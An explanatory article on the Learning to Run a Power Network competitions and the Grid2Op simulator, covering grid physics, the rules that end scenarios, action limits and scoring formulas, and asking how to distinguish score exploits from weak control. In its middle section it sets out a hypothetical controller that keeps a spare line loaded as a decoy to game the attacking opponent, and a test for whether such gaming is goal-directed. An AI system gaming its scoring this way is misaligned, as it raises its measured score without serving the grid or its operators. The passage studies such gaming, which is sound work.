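# Can the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions and Grid2Op tell deliberate exploits from weak control?

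## What are the power-network competitions and Grid2Op, and what would count as an exploit?

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs, here called controllers, operate a simulated electricity transmission grid. RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid, started the series in 2019. Every edition after the first has used Grid2Op, an open-source Python package that RTE developed and that researchers also use outside the competitions. The organisers rank controllers by score. A controller might raise its score by running the grid well or in some way the organisers overlooked, and it may not be clear from a log of its actions which it did. Telling the two apart requires some idea of what running a grid well involves.

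### What a grid operator does

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from power stations towards towns and factories. Its lines meet at substations, where generators and consumers (the "loads") also connect. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper for machine-learning researchers, lists the operator's ongoing duties: keep every line within its thermal limit, keep voltages within a set range, and keep generation equal to demand. In the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, the simulation handles voltage and balance, so contestants mostly have to keep lines within their thermal limits.

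Those limits exist because current heats metal. The heat grows with the square of the current (P = I²R), so a line carrying 20 per cent more current than its limit produces 44 per cent more heat than it would at the limit. Hot metal expands, the line sags, and eventually electricity can flash over to the ground, which Kelly and colleagues give as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. It is better to disconnect an overloaded line than to let it sag that far. The usual measure of how close a line is to overload is its loading, ρ, which is the current divided by the thermal limit. At ρ = 0.9 a line has a tenth of its capacity to spare, and above 1 it is overloaded.

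Disconnecting a line protects it but can overload its neighbours. Power spreads over the available paths according to their resistance, and operators cannot send it from a particular generator to a particular customer. If two identical parallel lines are each at ρ = 0.7 and one disconnects, the other carries both shares and its loading rises to 1.4. If that line then disconnects too, its power moves to the next lines, which may overload in turn. This is called a cascade, and it can end in a blackout.

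Operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. The two lines at 0.7 look safe but fail this rule. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, notes that the basic L2RPN rules are laxer. They require only that the grid survive as it stands, and an opponent that disconnects lines had to be added to push controllers towards safer operation.

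The remedies for an overloaded line differ considerably in cost. Kelly and colleagues rank them from cheapest to most expensive: switching a line in or out, reconfiguring a substation, changing how much the generators produce, and cutting customers off.

Rearranging a substation is the least obvious of these and the most important for L2RPN. Each substation in these simulations has two busbars, to which lines, generators and loads can connect. The substation is a single junction when everything is on one busbar. If the operator divides the connections between the two, it becomes two separate junctions, which changes the routes power takes through the grid. *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (Lerousseau, 2018) reports that this "node splitting" makes up most of the manual interventions by RTE's dispatchers.

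Lerousseau's example is a substation with one generator, one load and two lines. Each of the four elements can go on either of two busbars, which makes 16 arrangements, but only 8 are distinct because swapping the busbars changes nothing physical. Four of the 8 leave one element alone on a busbar, with no path for its current. Another puts the generator and the load together on a busbar with no line. That leaves three usable arrangements: everything together, or the generator paired with either line and the load with the other. The count roughly doubles with each added element, so a dozen elements give about 2,000 distinct arrangements before unusable ones are removed. Van der Sar and colleagues put the number of available actions on the 36-substation grid of 2020 at about 65,000.

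Line switching and node splitting are topology actions, which cost almost nothing because the operator owns the switches. Redispatching, which means ordering one generator to produce less and others to produce more, is expensive because the generators belong to other companies. Curtailment limits the output of wind or solar plants. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes it as something dispatchers do when there is too much renewable power or a local problem.

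Lerousseau writes the flows as Y = S(X, τ), where X is the injections (what each generator puts into the grid and each load takes out), τ is the topology, and S is the physics, which no one can change. Topology actions change τ cheaply, while redispatching and curtailment change X at a cost.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the leading entrants have trained their controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program observes the *state* of its environment (here, the condition of the grid), takes an *action*, and receives a numerical *reward*. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), the sum of all rewards r over time t, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99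 and a step every five minutes, a reward one day away carries about 5.5 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Because of this discounting, a controller trained that way may do little about tomorrow's overload.

Participants also don't have to train on the official score. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' retrospective on the largest 2020 competition, explains that they ranked controllers with a standard score function and left participants free to design their own training reward. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a hand-crafted reward may work better in practice. This makes exploits harder to identify, because a controller can behave oddly while competently pursuing a badly chosen training reward, and that behaviour then has little to do with the score.

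### The competitions since 2019

The first contest ran on pypownet, the simulator that Lerousseau's report describes. The organisers later rebuilt the contest's 14-substation grid in Grid2Op as a practice competition. The main accounts of the later editions are the survey by van der Sar and colleagues and the organisers' list of early winners on L2RPN's *Competitions* page. A conference programme, TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network Delft 2023* (2023), and a participant's account, Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), also cover 2023.

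| Edition | Grid | New element | First place | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCNN 2019 | 14 substations, 20 lines | First contest; topology actions only | Geirina | Serré and colleagues; L2RPN |
| WCCI 2020 | 36 substations, 59 lines | Larger grid; planned maintenance | Shhong (KAIST) | van der Sar and colleagues; L2RPN |
| NeurIPS 2020, robustness track | 36 substations | Opponent that disconnects lines; redispatching | RL_agent (Baidu) | Marot and colleagues; van der Sar and colleagues |
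| NeurIPS 2020, adaptability track | 118 substations | Unfamiliar energy mixes, with 10 to 30% renewables | RL_agent (Baidu) | Marot and colleagues; van der Sar and colleagues |
| ICAPS 2021 | 36 substations | Alarm that calls for a human operator's help | Team with a four-module controller | van der Sar and colleagues |
| WCCI 2022 | 186 lines, 62 generators, 91 loads | Seven batteries; under 3% fossil generation | Team behind AlphaZero-2022 | Serré and colleagues; van der Sar and colleagues |
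| Delft 2023 | As in 2022 | Repeat of the 2022 design | BYZ-UCSC | TU Delft; van der Sar and colleagues |
| Île-de-France 2023 | 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators, 99 loads | Carbon emissions as an objective; alerts about line attacks | LJN (inferred) | Artelys; van der Sar and colleagues |

Two entries in the table are less certain than the rest. As far as van der Sar and colleagues know, none of the 2021 winners wrote a paper, so the table identifies the first-placed team by its controller. The 2023 results are less certain because there were two contests that year. The one in Delft offered $3,000, according to CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023). The Île-de-France region and RTE announced a grand prize of up to €500,000 for theirs, as Jumelages-Partenariats reported in May 2023 in *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"*. Van der Sar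 and colleagues treat the two as a single competition under Delft's name, with LJN first and Artelys second. But TU Delft's programme lists BYZ-UCSC, ACT SMART and HybridAgent in the top three places, and Artelys' white paper is about the Île-de-France contest. The LJN and Artelys results almost certainly belong to the Île-de-France contest, though that is an inference. Because the survey merges the two contests, the Delft row's "as in 2022" is also a little uncertain.

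The series seems to have had no control competition since 2023, and related contests have moved to other tasks. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, ran one with RTE on faster power-flow calculation. In 2026, LF Energy advertised a "7K Challenge" in which entrants reconstruct a credible operating point for a national-scale grid. The nearest successor for control is the research benchmark in *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for several controllers acting on one grid.

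RTE no longer hosts Grid2Op alone. It is now a project of LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy branch, whose *Grid2Op* page lists it at the "Incubation" stage. Very few people maintain it. In October 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Grid2Op* record showed 2,828 code contributions in total, 2,015 of them under the main entry for Benjamin Donnot of RTE, and only one contributor in the past year. The current release in late 2026 is 1.12.6, and Grid2Op's Python Package Index page gives it a verification date of 14 October.

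According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, version 1.11.0 added an option to continue a scenario after a controller disconnects a load or a generator. The option is off by default, but turning it on changes the rules. A new experiment meant to be compared with an old competition therefore has to specify both the Grid2Op version and the settings.

### One step of play

A scenario is one run of the game, with fixed time series for demand, generation and maintenance. In the NeurIPS 2020 competition, each lasted a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps. Suppose one line is at ρ = 1.05 at three in the afternoon. The next step goes as follows.

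1. The controller receives an observation of the grid: the flow on every line, production and consumption at every node, how long each disconnected line has been out, and so on. In these competitions it sees the complete present state.
2. It may call the simulate function, which tries out a candidate action on the current or forecast state without committing to it. Here it might try a few node splits and find one that brings the line down to 0.93. The forecast contains no warning of coming attacks.
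3. It submits an action. Doing nothing is allowed, and is often what controllers choose when no line is near its limit.
4. Grid2Op checks the action against the operating rules, such as the waiting time before anyone may touch the same substation again.
5. The environment moves on five minutes. New demand and generation figures come in, perhaps together with a maintenance outage or an attack, and a power-flow solver calculates the current in every line. Lines with an overload that has lasted too long disconnect.
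6. The controller receives a reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the scenario runs out or the grid fails.

The solver in the fifth step is a separate component. The default is an open-source program called pandapower, but users can substitute another, according to the Grid2Op documentation. The documentation also includes restrictions that reflect the real world. For example, a controller cannot order a wind farm to produce more, since that would require more wind.

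The simulate function gives even a crude controller some foresight. Without any learning, a program can simulate every action on a short list and take the one that gives the lowest maximum ρ. Marot and colleagues found that all of the top ten teams on both tracks in 2020 used simulation. These controllers choose actions for their predicted effects on line loading, but a controller can seek low loadings without any representation of the competition score.

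### Exploits, weak control and goal-directed exploits

Here, an *exploit* is behaviour that raises the score in a way that the designers did not intend and that does not serve the grid. Marot and colleagues describe the opponent in the 2020 robustness track as a simple rule that disconnects one of the most loaded lines at random times. Imagine a controller that keeps a dispensable line more heavily loaded than the lines that matter. The attacks would fall on the dispensable line more often, more scenarios would run to the end, and the score would go up. A real grid would gain nothing, because lightning does not strike lines according to their load. The opponent's rule of attacking heavily loaded lines is an *exploitable regularity*, a stable feature of the game that a controller can use to raise its score without running the grid better.

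A strategy has to meet both halves of the definition to count as an exploit. Being unusual is not enough, because the organisers were hoping for some unusual strategies. Kelly and colleagues want to find cheap flexibility that human operators "are unaware of or unaccustomed to". A topology that no dispatcher would have thought of is a success if it relieves overloads and holds up when a line fails. Surprise is poor evidence of an exploit, so the main question is whether the behaviour serves the grid, meaning that it meets demand within the limits at a reasonable cost and would keep doing so under real disturbances.

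Some cases will still be hard to classify. Kelly and colleagues note that lines can run overloaded for short periods while the operator looks for a solution. A controller that uses this allowance in an emergency is doing what a human operator would do, but one that relies on it every afternoon to avoid paying for redispatching is at least questionable. The designers' intentions may not have been precise enough to settle whether that counts as an exploit.

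*Weak control* is failure or odd behaviour caused by a lack of skill, information or feasible options. An unskilled controller might respond to a line at ρ = 1.1 by splitting the wrong substation, which overloads a neighbouring line and causes a blackout. A skilled controller can also fail if the right substation is still in its waiting time or maintenance has taken out the only alternative route.

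Weak control can produce the same log of actions as the exploit above. A poorly trained controller might never have learned the node split that would relieve the spare line. It would then leave that line heavily loaded, the opponent would keep attacking it, and the controller would score higher by luck, without intending the line as a decoy.

A *goal-directed exploit* is one that the controller chooses because of its effect on the score, so the behaviour changes when that effect changes. Suppose the organisers swap in an opponent that picks lines regardless of loading, and keep the grid, demand and weather the same. Overloading a spare line as a decoy no longer helps the score. If the controller can find out about the swap and then stops overloading the line, it was doing so for the sake of the score. If it finds out and continues, that explanation looks much weaker.

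A controller that carries on after the swap may still have been exploiting the opponent. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so it can produce a decoy habit in a neural network without any plan to fool the opponent. Whether the behaviour is an exploit depends on its effect on the score and the grid, while whether it is goal-directed depends on why the controller does it. The controller must also be able to find out about the swap, because a fixed network with no information about the opponent's rule could not react to the change even if its behaviour had been goal-directed.

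Marot and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would speed up research on grid control, as ImageNet did for computer vision. Ranking by average score is reasonable for that purpose, but the competitions were never meant to make these distinctions. To guard against overfitting, the organisers used hidden scenarios for the final ranking. However, those scenarios came from the same statistical distribution as the ones behind the public leaderboard, and the evaluation environment had been fixed early on. A trick that relied on memorised data would probably have failed in the final test, but one that relied on the opponent's rule would still have worked.

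The adaptability track comes closest to the right kind of experiment because its designers changed the energy mix between training and testing, but this also changed the control problem itself. To detect a goal-directed exploit, they would instead need to change the reward for the behaviour while keeping the control problem the same. The organisers also screened entries for rule-breaking, at least in the WCCI 2020 contest, where the final leaderboard on L2RPN's page covers only submissions that complied with the rules. The decoy in the example, however, breaks no operating rule, since it only leaves a line heavily loaded.

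## What ends a scenario, and what may a controller do?

If the decoy line's loading went above 1 and stayed there, the environment would disconnect the line within twenty minutes, and losing lines can end the scenario. The exact rules help distinguish exploits from weak control because they explain some behaviour that would otherwise look suspicious.

### How a scenario ends

According to CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the rules page for the robustness track, a scenario ends in a game over if any load loses power, more than one power plant is disconnected, or the grid splits into separate islands. These conditions all concern connections, so a badly overloaded grid that still supplies every load has not failed yet.

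The current version of Grid2Op is stricter about power plants than the 2020 competition rules. Its source code ends a scenario when a single load or generator is disconnected, unless the user has turned on the option to continue without it. The competition ran on version 1.2.2, so a replay on a current release might end earlier than the rules suggest. A scenario also ends if the solver finds no set of flows that satisfies the physics.

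Redispatching can also end a scenario. Generators have a maximum output and a ramp limit, which is the most their output can change in one step. If a controller has already pushed several generators to their maximum, the rest may be unable to meet a rise in demand. Grid2Op's error message then gives "over usage" of redispatching as the cause. The 2020 rules page doesn't mention this ending, but it almost certainly applied. According to the change log that Safety CLI republishes, the same release added this ending and gave the overload setting its present name, which the 2020 rules use.

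Curtailment, which was added to the competitions later, carries the same risk. Grid2Op's *Parameters*, the documentation page for adjustable settings, gives an example in which the generators can add at most 100 MW in one step, but a controller's curtailment and battery orders together require 110 MW. By default, that ends the scenario. An optional setting reduces the order to what is feasible. The documentation calls this a bit like "cheating", because the correction uses exact information about what will happen next. In all these cases the scenario can end with every line under its limit, so a game over doesn't always mean that the controller mishandled an overload.

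The rules were harsher in 2019, when any cascading failure ended the scenario with a score of zero (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, 2019). Scenarios lasted one to three days, so a cascade at the last of 864 steps wiped out a controller's score from all the earlier ones. In 2020, a cascade that left everyone connected did not end the scenario, and the penalty for a blackout depended on the time remaining, so later failures were penalised less.

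The 2019 penalty seems to have affected controller design. Marot and colleagues say that participants concentrated on avoiding game overs, because a single one was enough to lose the contest, and that most controllers took few actions. If a 2019 controller does not make an easy improvement, the reason may therefore be its designer's caution more than a lack of skill.

### From overload to disconnection

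A line "trips" when automatic protection disconnects it. Under the 2020 rules, two kinds of overload can trip a line. In a soft overload, the current is above the thermal limit but no more than twice the limit, and the line trips only if this lasts for several steps. In a hard overload, the current is more than twice the limit and the line trips at once. The controller may reconnect a tripped line only after 12 steps, or one hour.

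The text of the rules page allows a soft overload to last two steps, but the page's list of settings gives three. The list is almost certainly right. CodaLab presents it as the values used to test submissions and prints it twice, with three steps both times. The two-step figure matches Grid2Op's default, which applies only if an environment doesn't set its own value. Two steps was also the reaction time in 2019, so the figure may be left over from the earlier rules. Anyone who runs the environment can check the value by printing `env.parameters`.

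When three overloaded steps are allowed, Grid2Op trips the line on the fourth in a row. Its code keeps a counter for each line and trips the line when the counter exceeds the allowed number. A single step at or below the limit resets the counter, so a controller could in principle run a line over its limit for three steps out of every four without tripping it.

Within each five-minute step, the current code works through overloads as follows.

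1. The solver calculates the current in every line.
2. The program marks every connected line above 200 per cent of its limit.
3. It adds one to the counter of every overloaded line, and marks any line with a counter that is now above three.
4. If there are no marked lines, the step ends. Otherwise the program disconnects all of them together.
5. The solver recalculates the flows and the program returns to the second point. A game over stops the process.

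A counter can rise only once per step, however many times the program repeats this loop. A line that becomes overloaded because its neighbour has just tripped therefore normally gets its own three steps of grace, unless the extra current takes it above 200 per cent. A cascade that spreads through the counters is slow enough to give a controller time to respond, while one that spreads through the hard limit finishes within one step.

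This is how the current code works, but the 2020 version may have differed in detail. The change logs list at least two relevant fixes since the early releases, one to the cascade calculation and one to the protection settings.

### An invented cascade

Suppose three lines, A, B and C, are the only connection between a group of power stations and a city. The lines have the same resistance, so they share the current equally. Their thermal limits are 280, 400 and 460 amperes, respectively. The city draws 900 amperes at first and 960 by the seventh step. The controller does nothing throughout. These numbers are invented.

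| Step | Loading of A | Loading of B | Loading of C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.65 | A's counter rises to 3 |
| 4, first calculation | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.65 | A's counter reaches 4 and A trips |
| 4, second calculation | Out | 1.13 | 0.98 | B's counter starts at 1 |
| 5 and 6 | Out | 1.13 | 0.98 | B's counter rises to 3 |
| 7, first calculation | Out | 1.20 | 1.04 | B's counter reaches 4 and B trips |
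| 7, second calculation | Out | Out | 2.09 | C trips at once |
| 7, third calculation | Out | Out | Out | The city has no supply and the scenario ends |

The cascade takes half an hour from the first overload to the blackout, and for most of that time it is slow enough for a competent controller to stop. The controller would see A's overload after step 1 and could act in steps 2, 3 and 4, since an action takes effect before the solver runs. It would have three more chances to act after B became overloaded. It could not stop the final stage, because line C goes from a slight overload to 209 per cent of its limit within step 7, before the controller receives another observation.

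If the limit were two tolerated steps instead of three, A would trip in step 3 and the controller would have one fewer chance to act. The contradiction in the rules page therefore matters when judging whether a controller had time to react.

### Limits on actions

In the 2020 competition, a controller could rearrange one substation and switch one line per step. It then could not act on that substation or line again for three steps, a waiting period called a cooldown. Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game* demonstrates the cooldown by disconnecting a line and then repeating the command. The environment rejects the first three repeats and accepts the fourth. A controller that rearranges a substation at step 2 therefore cannot do so again until step 6.

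Together with the overload rule, this usually gives a controller only one attempt per substation. In the invented cascade, suppose one way of splitting a substation would relieve line A, but the controller chooses the wrong split there in step 2. It cannot correct the mistake until step 6, and A trips in step 4. It may still try other substations in steps 3 and 4, if any of them would help. An observer who saw only steps 3 and 4 might think the controller was letting line A trip on purpose.

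An action that breaks one of these rules is *illegal*. Whether an action is illegal depends on the settings and the moment, so an order that is illegal at step 3 may be legal at step 6. Another example of an illegal action in the documentation is switching a line that is out for maintenance. An *ambiguous* action contradicts itself, such as an order to disconnect a line and also attach it to the second busbar. It has no clear meaning under any settings, and Grid2Op does not accept it.

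In the first contest, in 2019, an illegal action scored zero for that step, and so did an action that left the solver without a solution. Grid2Op instead replaces an illegal action with doing nothing. It adds no separate penalty, although the controller loses the chance to do something useful in that step. If the grid is calm, the mistake may have no effect, so a training reward based only on the state of the grid does little to discourage it.

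The replacement covers the whole action, so if a controller combines a legal rearrangement with a forbidden switch, neither takes place. On the grid, this looks the same as a decision to wait. The information the environment returns after each step distinguishes the two, because it includes a flag for illegal actions and a message with the reason. A study of controller behaviour therefore needs the submitted actions and these flags as well as a record of what happened on the grid.

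The competition also had a rule, stated on CodaLab, that a submission must not change the game's environment in any way. The organisers ran the submitted code on their own servers, checked for such changes, and would have treated them as cheating.

### Line switches inside substation actions

The limits on substations and lines are separate, so a controller can act on a substation and a line in the same step. In the documentation's example, an action rearranges substation 1 and disconnects line 10 at once. The environment accepts it and starts a three-step cooldown on each. The default rules don't count redispatching towards either limit.

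A controller can also switch a line through a substation. Each line ends at two substations, and an order that rearranges a substation can specify "disconnected" for a line instead of a busbar, as the documentation shows with line 4 at substation 1. Grid2Op applies cooldowns according to what an action does, not how it is written, so this order starts a cooldown on both the substation and the line. A controller therefore cannot avoid a line's cooldown by switching the line through a substation.

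The same principle can lead Grid2Op to reject an action unexpectedly. In the next step of the example, the controller tries to rearrange substation 4, which is at the other end of the disconnected line and which it has not changed before. The new arrangement assigns a busbar to every element there, including the end of line 4, and Grid2Op counts that as an attempt to reconnect the line. The line is still in its cooldown, so the environment rejects the entire action. Grid2Op accepts the same rearrangement if the action leaves out line 4. Since version 1.8.0, Grid2Op has had a function that automatically removes such lines from an action.

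A controller could know which rearrangement the grid needed and still fail because of this detail. That failure would be weak control in the sense used here, but it would have more to do with the software than with electricity. It might also depend on the software version. According to the change log that Safety CLI republishes, assigning a busbar to a disconnected line used to count as a substation operation, but in a later release it no longer did.

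### Adjustable difficulty

The organisers supplied easier versions of the 2020 environment so that participants could train a controller in stages. The table compares these versions with the competition settings and Grid2Op's defaults.

| Setting | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Competition | Grid2Op default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded lines trip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overloaded steps tolerated | 9,999 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
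| Immediate trip above | 9,999 times the limit | 300% | 250% | 200% | 200% |
| Steps before reconnection | 0 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Cooldown on lines and substations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A controller may act on at most one substation and one line per step at every level. Level 0 removes cascades and, according to the rules page, avoids any blackout. That claim may be too strong, because in the current code a controller can still end the scenario if its own switching cuts off a load.

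Training in stages had already worked in 2019. LearningRL, one of the teams that finished every test scenario, first trained its controller in an easy mode with no game overs and then moved to the full rules. But a controller trained in stages could keep habits from the easier levels. At level 1, a line can stay overloaded for half an hour, and the controller can rearrange the same substation at every step. A controller that kept those habits in the competition would let lines trip and submit many illegal actions, and someone who didn't know its training history might think this was deliberate.

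Researchers can use the adjustable settings to change one rule while keeping the grid, demand and weather the same. The usual method, shown in the documentation's example, is to create a new set of parameters, change a few of them, and pass the set to the environment, but any parameter left unchanged then takes the Grid2Op default instead of the competition value. A researcher who meant only to relax the hard limit would also remove the cooldowns and shorten the tolerated overload from three steps to two. It is safer to read the environment's existing parameters, change the one of interest, and put them back, as the page on the rules does.

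Settings also have no effect if the chosen rule set ignores them. Grid2Op's `AlwaysLegal` rule set, for example, accepts every action, even one that breaks a three-step cooldown. Another rule set divides the grid into areas and applies the limits within each one, so two substations in different areas can change in the same step.

### Limits on simulation

In 2020 the simulate function could predict one step ahead. Each call returns the predicted grid state, the predicted reward, and whether the action would end the scenario. A controller can therefore choose the action with the highest predicted reward without checking line loadings. The participant configures this reward, which may differ from the official score.

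The 2020 settings don't limit the number of simulate calls, but the time limit restricted them in practice. A submission had to finish all 24 scenarios in 30 minutes according to the competition's terms, or 20 minutes according to its instructions. A controller that survived every scenario would play 48,384 steps, which leaves between 25 and 37 milliseconds for each. The organisers recommended a fast solver called LightSim2Grid, which ran 618 steps per second on a desktop computer with a grid of the same size. At that speed, a controller could run roughly 15 to 23 calculations per step, though a simulate call doesn't take exactly as long as a real step and the competition servers may have been faster or slower. That is far fewer than the roughly 65,000 available actions, so controllers needed a short list of candidates. They could also save time in calm periods and use it when a line came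 close to its limit.

A later release added one setting that caps the calls in each step and another that caps them over the whole scenario. Both are unlimited by default. Researchers can also write their own rule for when to refuse a call. An explicit cap suits experiments better than a time limit because it doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. It would let a researcher compare the same controller on the same scenario with and without the ability to look ahead.

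## How are controllers scored?

The organisers have changed the scoring rules for almost every edition. Behaviour that raised a controller's score one year might make no difference the next, so anyone who suspects an exploit first has to work out what raised scores that year.

### Spare capacity in 2019

The first contest scored controllers on how much room they left on the lines. Marot and colleagues define a line's margin as max(0, 1 − ρ), so a line at 70 per cent of its limit has a margin of 0.3 and an overloaded line has a margin of zero. A function then converts each margin x into points:

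f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²

The score for a step is the sum of f over all lines, and the score for a scenario is the sum over all steps. Up to the thermal limit, the margin x equals 1 − ρ, so f = 1 − (1 − x)² reduces to 1 − ρ². A line at ρ = 0.5 earns 0.75 points per step, and a line at ρ = 0.9 earns 0.19. A line at ρ = 1.1 earns zero, rather than the −0.21 that 1 − ρ² would give, because the margin cannot fall below zero.

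The organisers chose this curve because heavily loaded lines are the first to become bottlenecks. Lowering a line's load from 0.9 to 0.8 earns 0.17 points per step, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 earns only 0.05. Energy losses also grow with the square of the current, so a high score tends to go with low losses. The match isn't exact, because the formula ignores differences in resistance between lines.

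A game over wiped out the points for the whole scenario. Suppose 19 of the grid's 20 lines sit at ρ = 0.5 and the last sits at 0.9. Over a three-day scenario of 864 steps, a controller that changes nothing scores about 12,476 points. Bringing the last line down to 0.5 for the whole scenario would raise the score to 12,960, a gain of 484. But if the necessary switching raised the risk of a game over from zero to 3.7 per cent, the expected gain would disappear.

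### Operating cost in 2020

In 2020 the organisers stopped paying for spare capacity and measured cost instead. The rules page on CodaLab adds up three costs, where p is the market price of electricity at that moment:

- Energy losses cost the energy lost as heat times p.
- Redispatching costs twice the redispatched energy times p. When one generator produces more and another produces less, the operator has to pay both.
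- A blackout costs the unserved load times p times β for every remaining step of the scenario. β is a factor greater than 1.

In symbols, the cost of a scenario is:

c = Σ (losses × p + 2 × redispatched energy × p) + Σ (load × p × β)

The first sum covers the steps before a game over, and the second covers the steps after it. If the controller reaches the end, the second sum is zero. Switching lines and splitting substations have no term of their own, so they affect the cost only through losses, redispatching and survival. Spare capacity has no term either. A controller that rearranged a calm grid to lower its line loadings would have gained points in 2019, but in 2020 only if the change also cut losses or prevented later trouble.

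Total costs can reach billions of dollars, which makes them awkward to compare, so the organisers convert each scenario's cost to a scale with four fixed points.

| Score | Reference case |
|---|---|
| −100 | Blackout at the very start |
| 0 | The do-nothing controller on the same scenario |
| 80 | A theoretical controller that completes the scenario because overloaded lines never trip, and that only reconnects lines after maintenance |
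| 100 | The same theoretical controller with energy losses 20 per cent lower |

The conversion is linear between neighbouring points, and the leaderboard shows the average over 24 scenarios. No real controller can copy the 80-point case, because overloaded lines do trip in the competition. The organisers also warn that a score of 100 may be impossible to reach.

### One scenario worked through

In a hypothetical scenario of 2,016 steps, customers use 100 MWh per step, the lines lose 3 MWh per step, electricity costs €50 per MWh and β is 2. A normal step then costs 3 × 50 = €150, and a step of blackout costs 100 × 50 × 2 = €10,000. If the grid runs for 504 steps under the do-nothing controller before blacking out, the total cost is 504 × 150 + 1,512 × 10,000 = €15,195,600. A controller with this cost scores zero.

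The table adds four imaginary controllers. B and C each redispatch 5 MWh in each of 100 steps, which costs 100 × 2 × 5 × 50 = €50,000. A and D don't redispatch.

| Case | Steps survived | Cost (€) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | 0 | 20,160,000 | −100 |
| Controller A | 252 | 17,677,800 | −50 |
| Do-nothing controller | 504 | 15,195,600 | 0 |
| Controller B | 1,512 | 5,316,800 | 53.1 |
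| Controller C | 2,016 | 352,400 | 79.7 |
| 80-point reference | 2,016 | 302,400 | 80 |
| Controller D, with 10% lower losses | 2,016 | 272,160 | 90 |
| 100-point reference | 2,016 | 241,920 | 100 |

Controller B's score, for example, is 80 × (15,195,600 − 5,316,800) ÷ (15,195,600 − 302,400), or 53.1.

Up to 80 points, the score is almost a measure of survival time. Controller B survives for two-thirds of the time between the do-nothing controller's blackout and the end of the scenario, and it earns about two-thirds of the 80 points. Its €50,000 of redispatching hardly affects its score. The same spending lowers controller C's score by only 0.3 points, so there is little to gain from economising on redispatching that has any chance of preventing a blackout. The value of β also has little effect, because a higher β raises the cost of the reference cases too. With β at 4, controller B would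 score 53.2.

The scale is steeper below zero. In this scenario, each step that a controller survives beyond the do-nothing controller adds about 0.05 points, while each step short of it subtracts about 0.2. The difference is much larger when the do-nothing controller fails early. If that controller lasted only 15 steps, one that failed three steps (15 minutes) sooner would lose 20 points. Marot and colleagues report that controllers in the NeurIPS 2020 competition sometimes lost up to 20 points over a few steps, and they suggest softening the scale around zero.

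A score of −100 may be unrelated to control. According to the rules page, it probably means that the submission was invalid. Marot and colleagues report that the organisers also gave −100 to any controller that exceeded the time limit.

### When doing nothing is enough

The do-nothing controller can complete some easy scenarios. Its score is zero by definition, so in these scenarios the 0-point and 80-point cases would be nearly the same result. The organisers therefore skip the 80-point stage and run the scale from 0 for the do-nothing controller's cost to 100 for the low-loss case. A controller that finishes such a scenario without reducing losses earns 0.

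In May 2020, the account of the team that had won the 2019 contest asked on the practice competition's forum why a controller that had completed a scenario without a blackout had scored −0.0 (djmax008, 2020, *Score Issue*). Benjamin Donnot of RTE replied that the score was not a bug. The controller had done as well as doing nothing, which was enough to finish that scenario, and it had not lowered the operating costs.

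Suppose the do-nothing controller completes the hypothetical scenario above at a cost of €302,400. A controller that also finishes but cuts losses by 10 per cent now scores 50. One that finishes with the usual losses and spends €50,000 on redispatching scores about −0.3. One that causes a blackout halfway through scores −50, so an unnecessary blackout lowers the score far more than unnecessary spending does.

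The special case also makes leaderboard averages harder to interpret. If the do-nothing controller completes 6 of the 24 scenarios, a controller that completes all 24 without reducing losses scores 0 on those 6 and 80 on the other 18, for an average of 60. Another controller could reach the same average by failing some of the hard scenarios and reducing losses on the easy ones.

Marot and colleagues found that no participant in the NeurIPS 2020 competition won the points for lower losses. On an easy scenario, even the best controllers therefore seem to have had almost nothing to gain by acting and a good deal to lose. The scoring favoured a controller that stayed passive, whether or not it could have run the grid more efficiently.

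### Alarms in 2021

The 2021 contest asked controllers to warn a human operator before they lost control of the grid. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, give the combined formula:

Score = 0.7 × operating-cost score + 0.3 × alarm score

The operating-cost part used the 2020 scale. For the alarm part, the organisers divided the grid into three areas, and each alarm had to name one of them. A controller received the full 100 points if it completed the scenario and −200 if it caused a blackout without raising a valid alarm. If it caused a blackout but had raised a valid alarm, its score depended on the alarm's timing and on whether the alarm named the right area.

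An alarm was valid if the blackout followed 10 to 60 minutes later, and the ideal interval was 35 minutes. The reasoning was that an operator needs time to study the problem, but that a warning more than an hour ahead is not selective enough. For an alarm m minutes before the blackout, the printed formula is:

Alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| ÷ 25) × F

F is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. If a controller raised several valid alarms, only the best counted.

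However, the published results don't follow this formula. The table compares the formula with a version that squares the fraction |35 − m| ÷ 25 and sets F to two-thirds. All the alarms in the table named the wrong area.

| Minutes before blackout | Printed formula | Squared version | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40.2 | 56.0 | 56 |
| 40 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 64 |
| 35 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
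| 20 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 15 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 24 |

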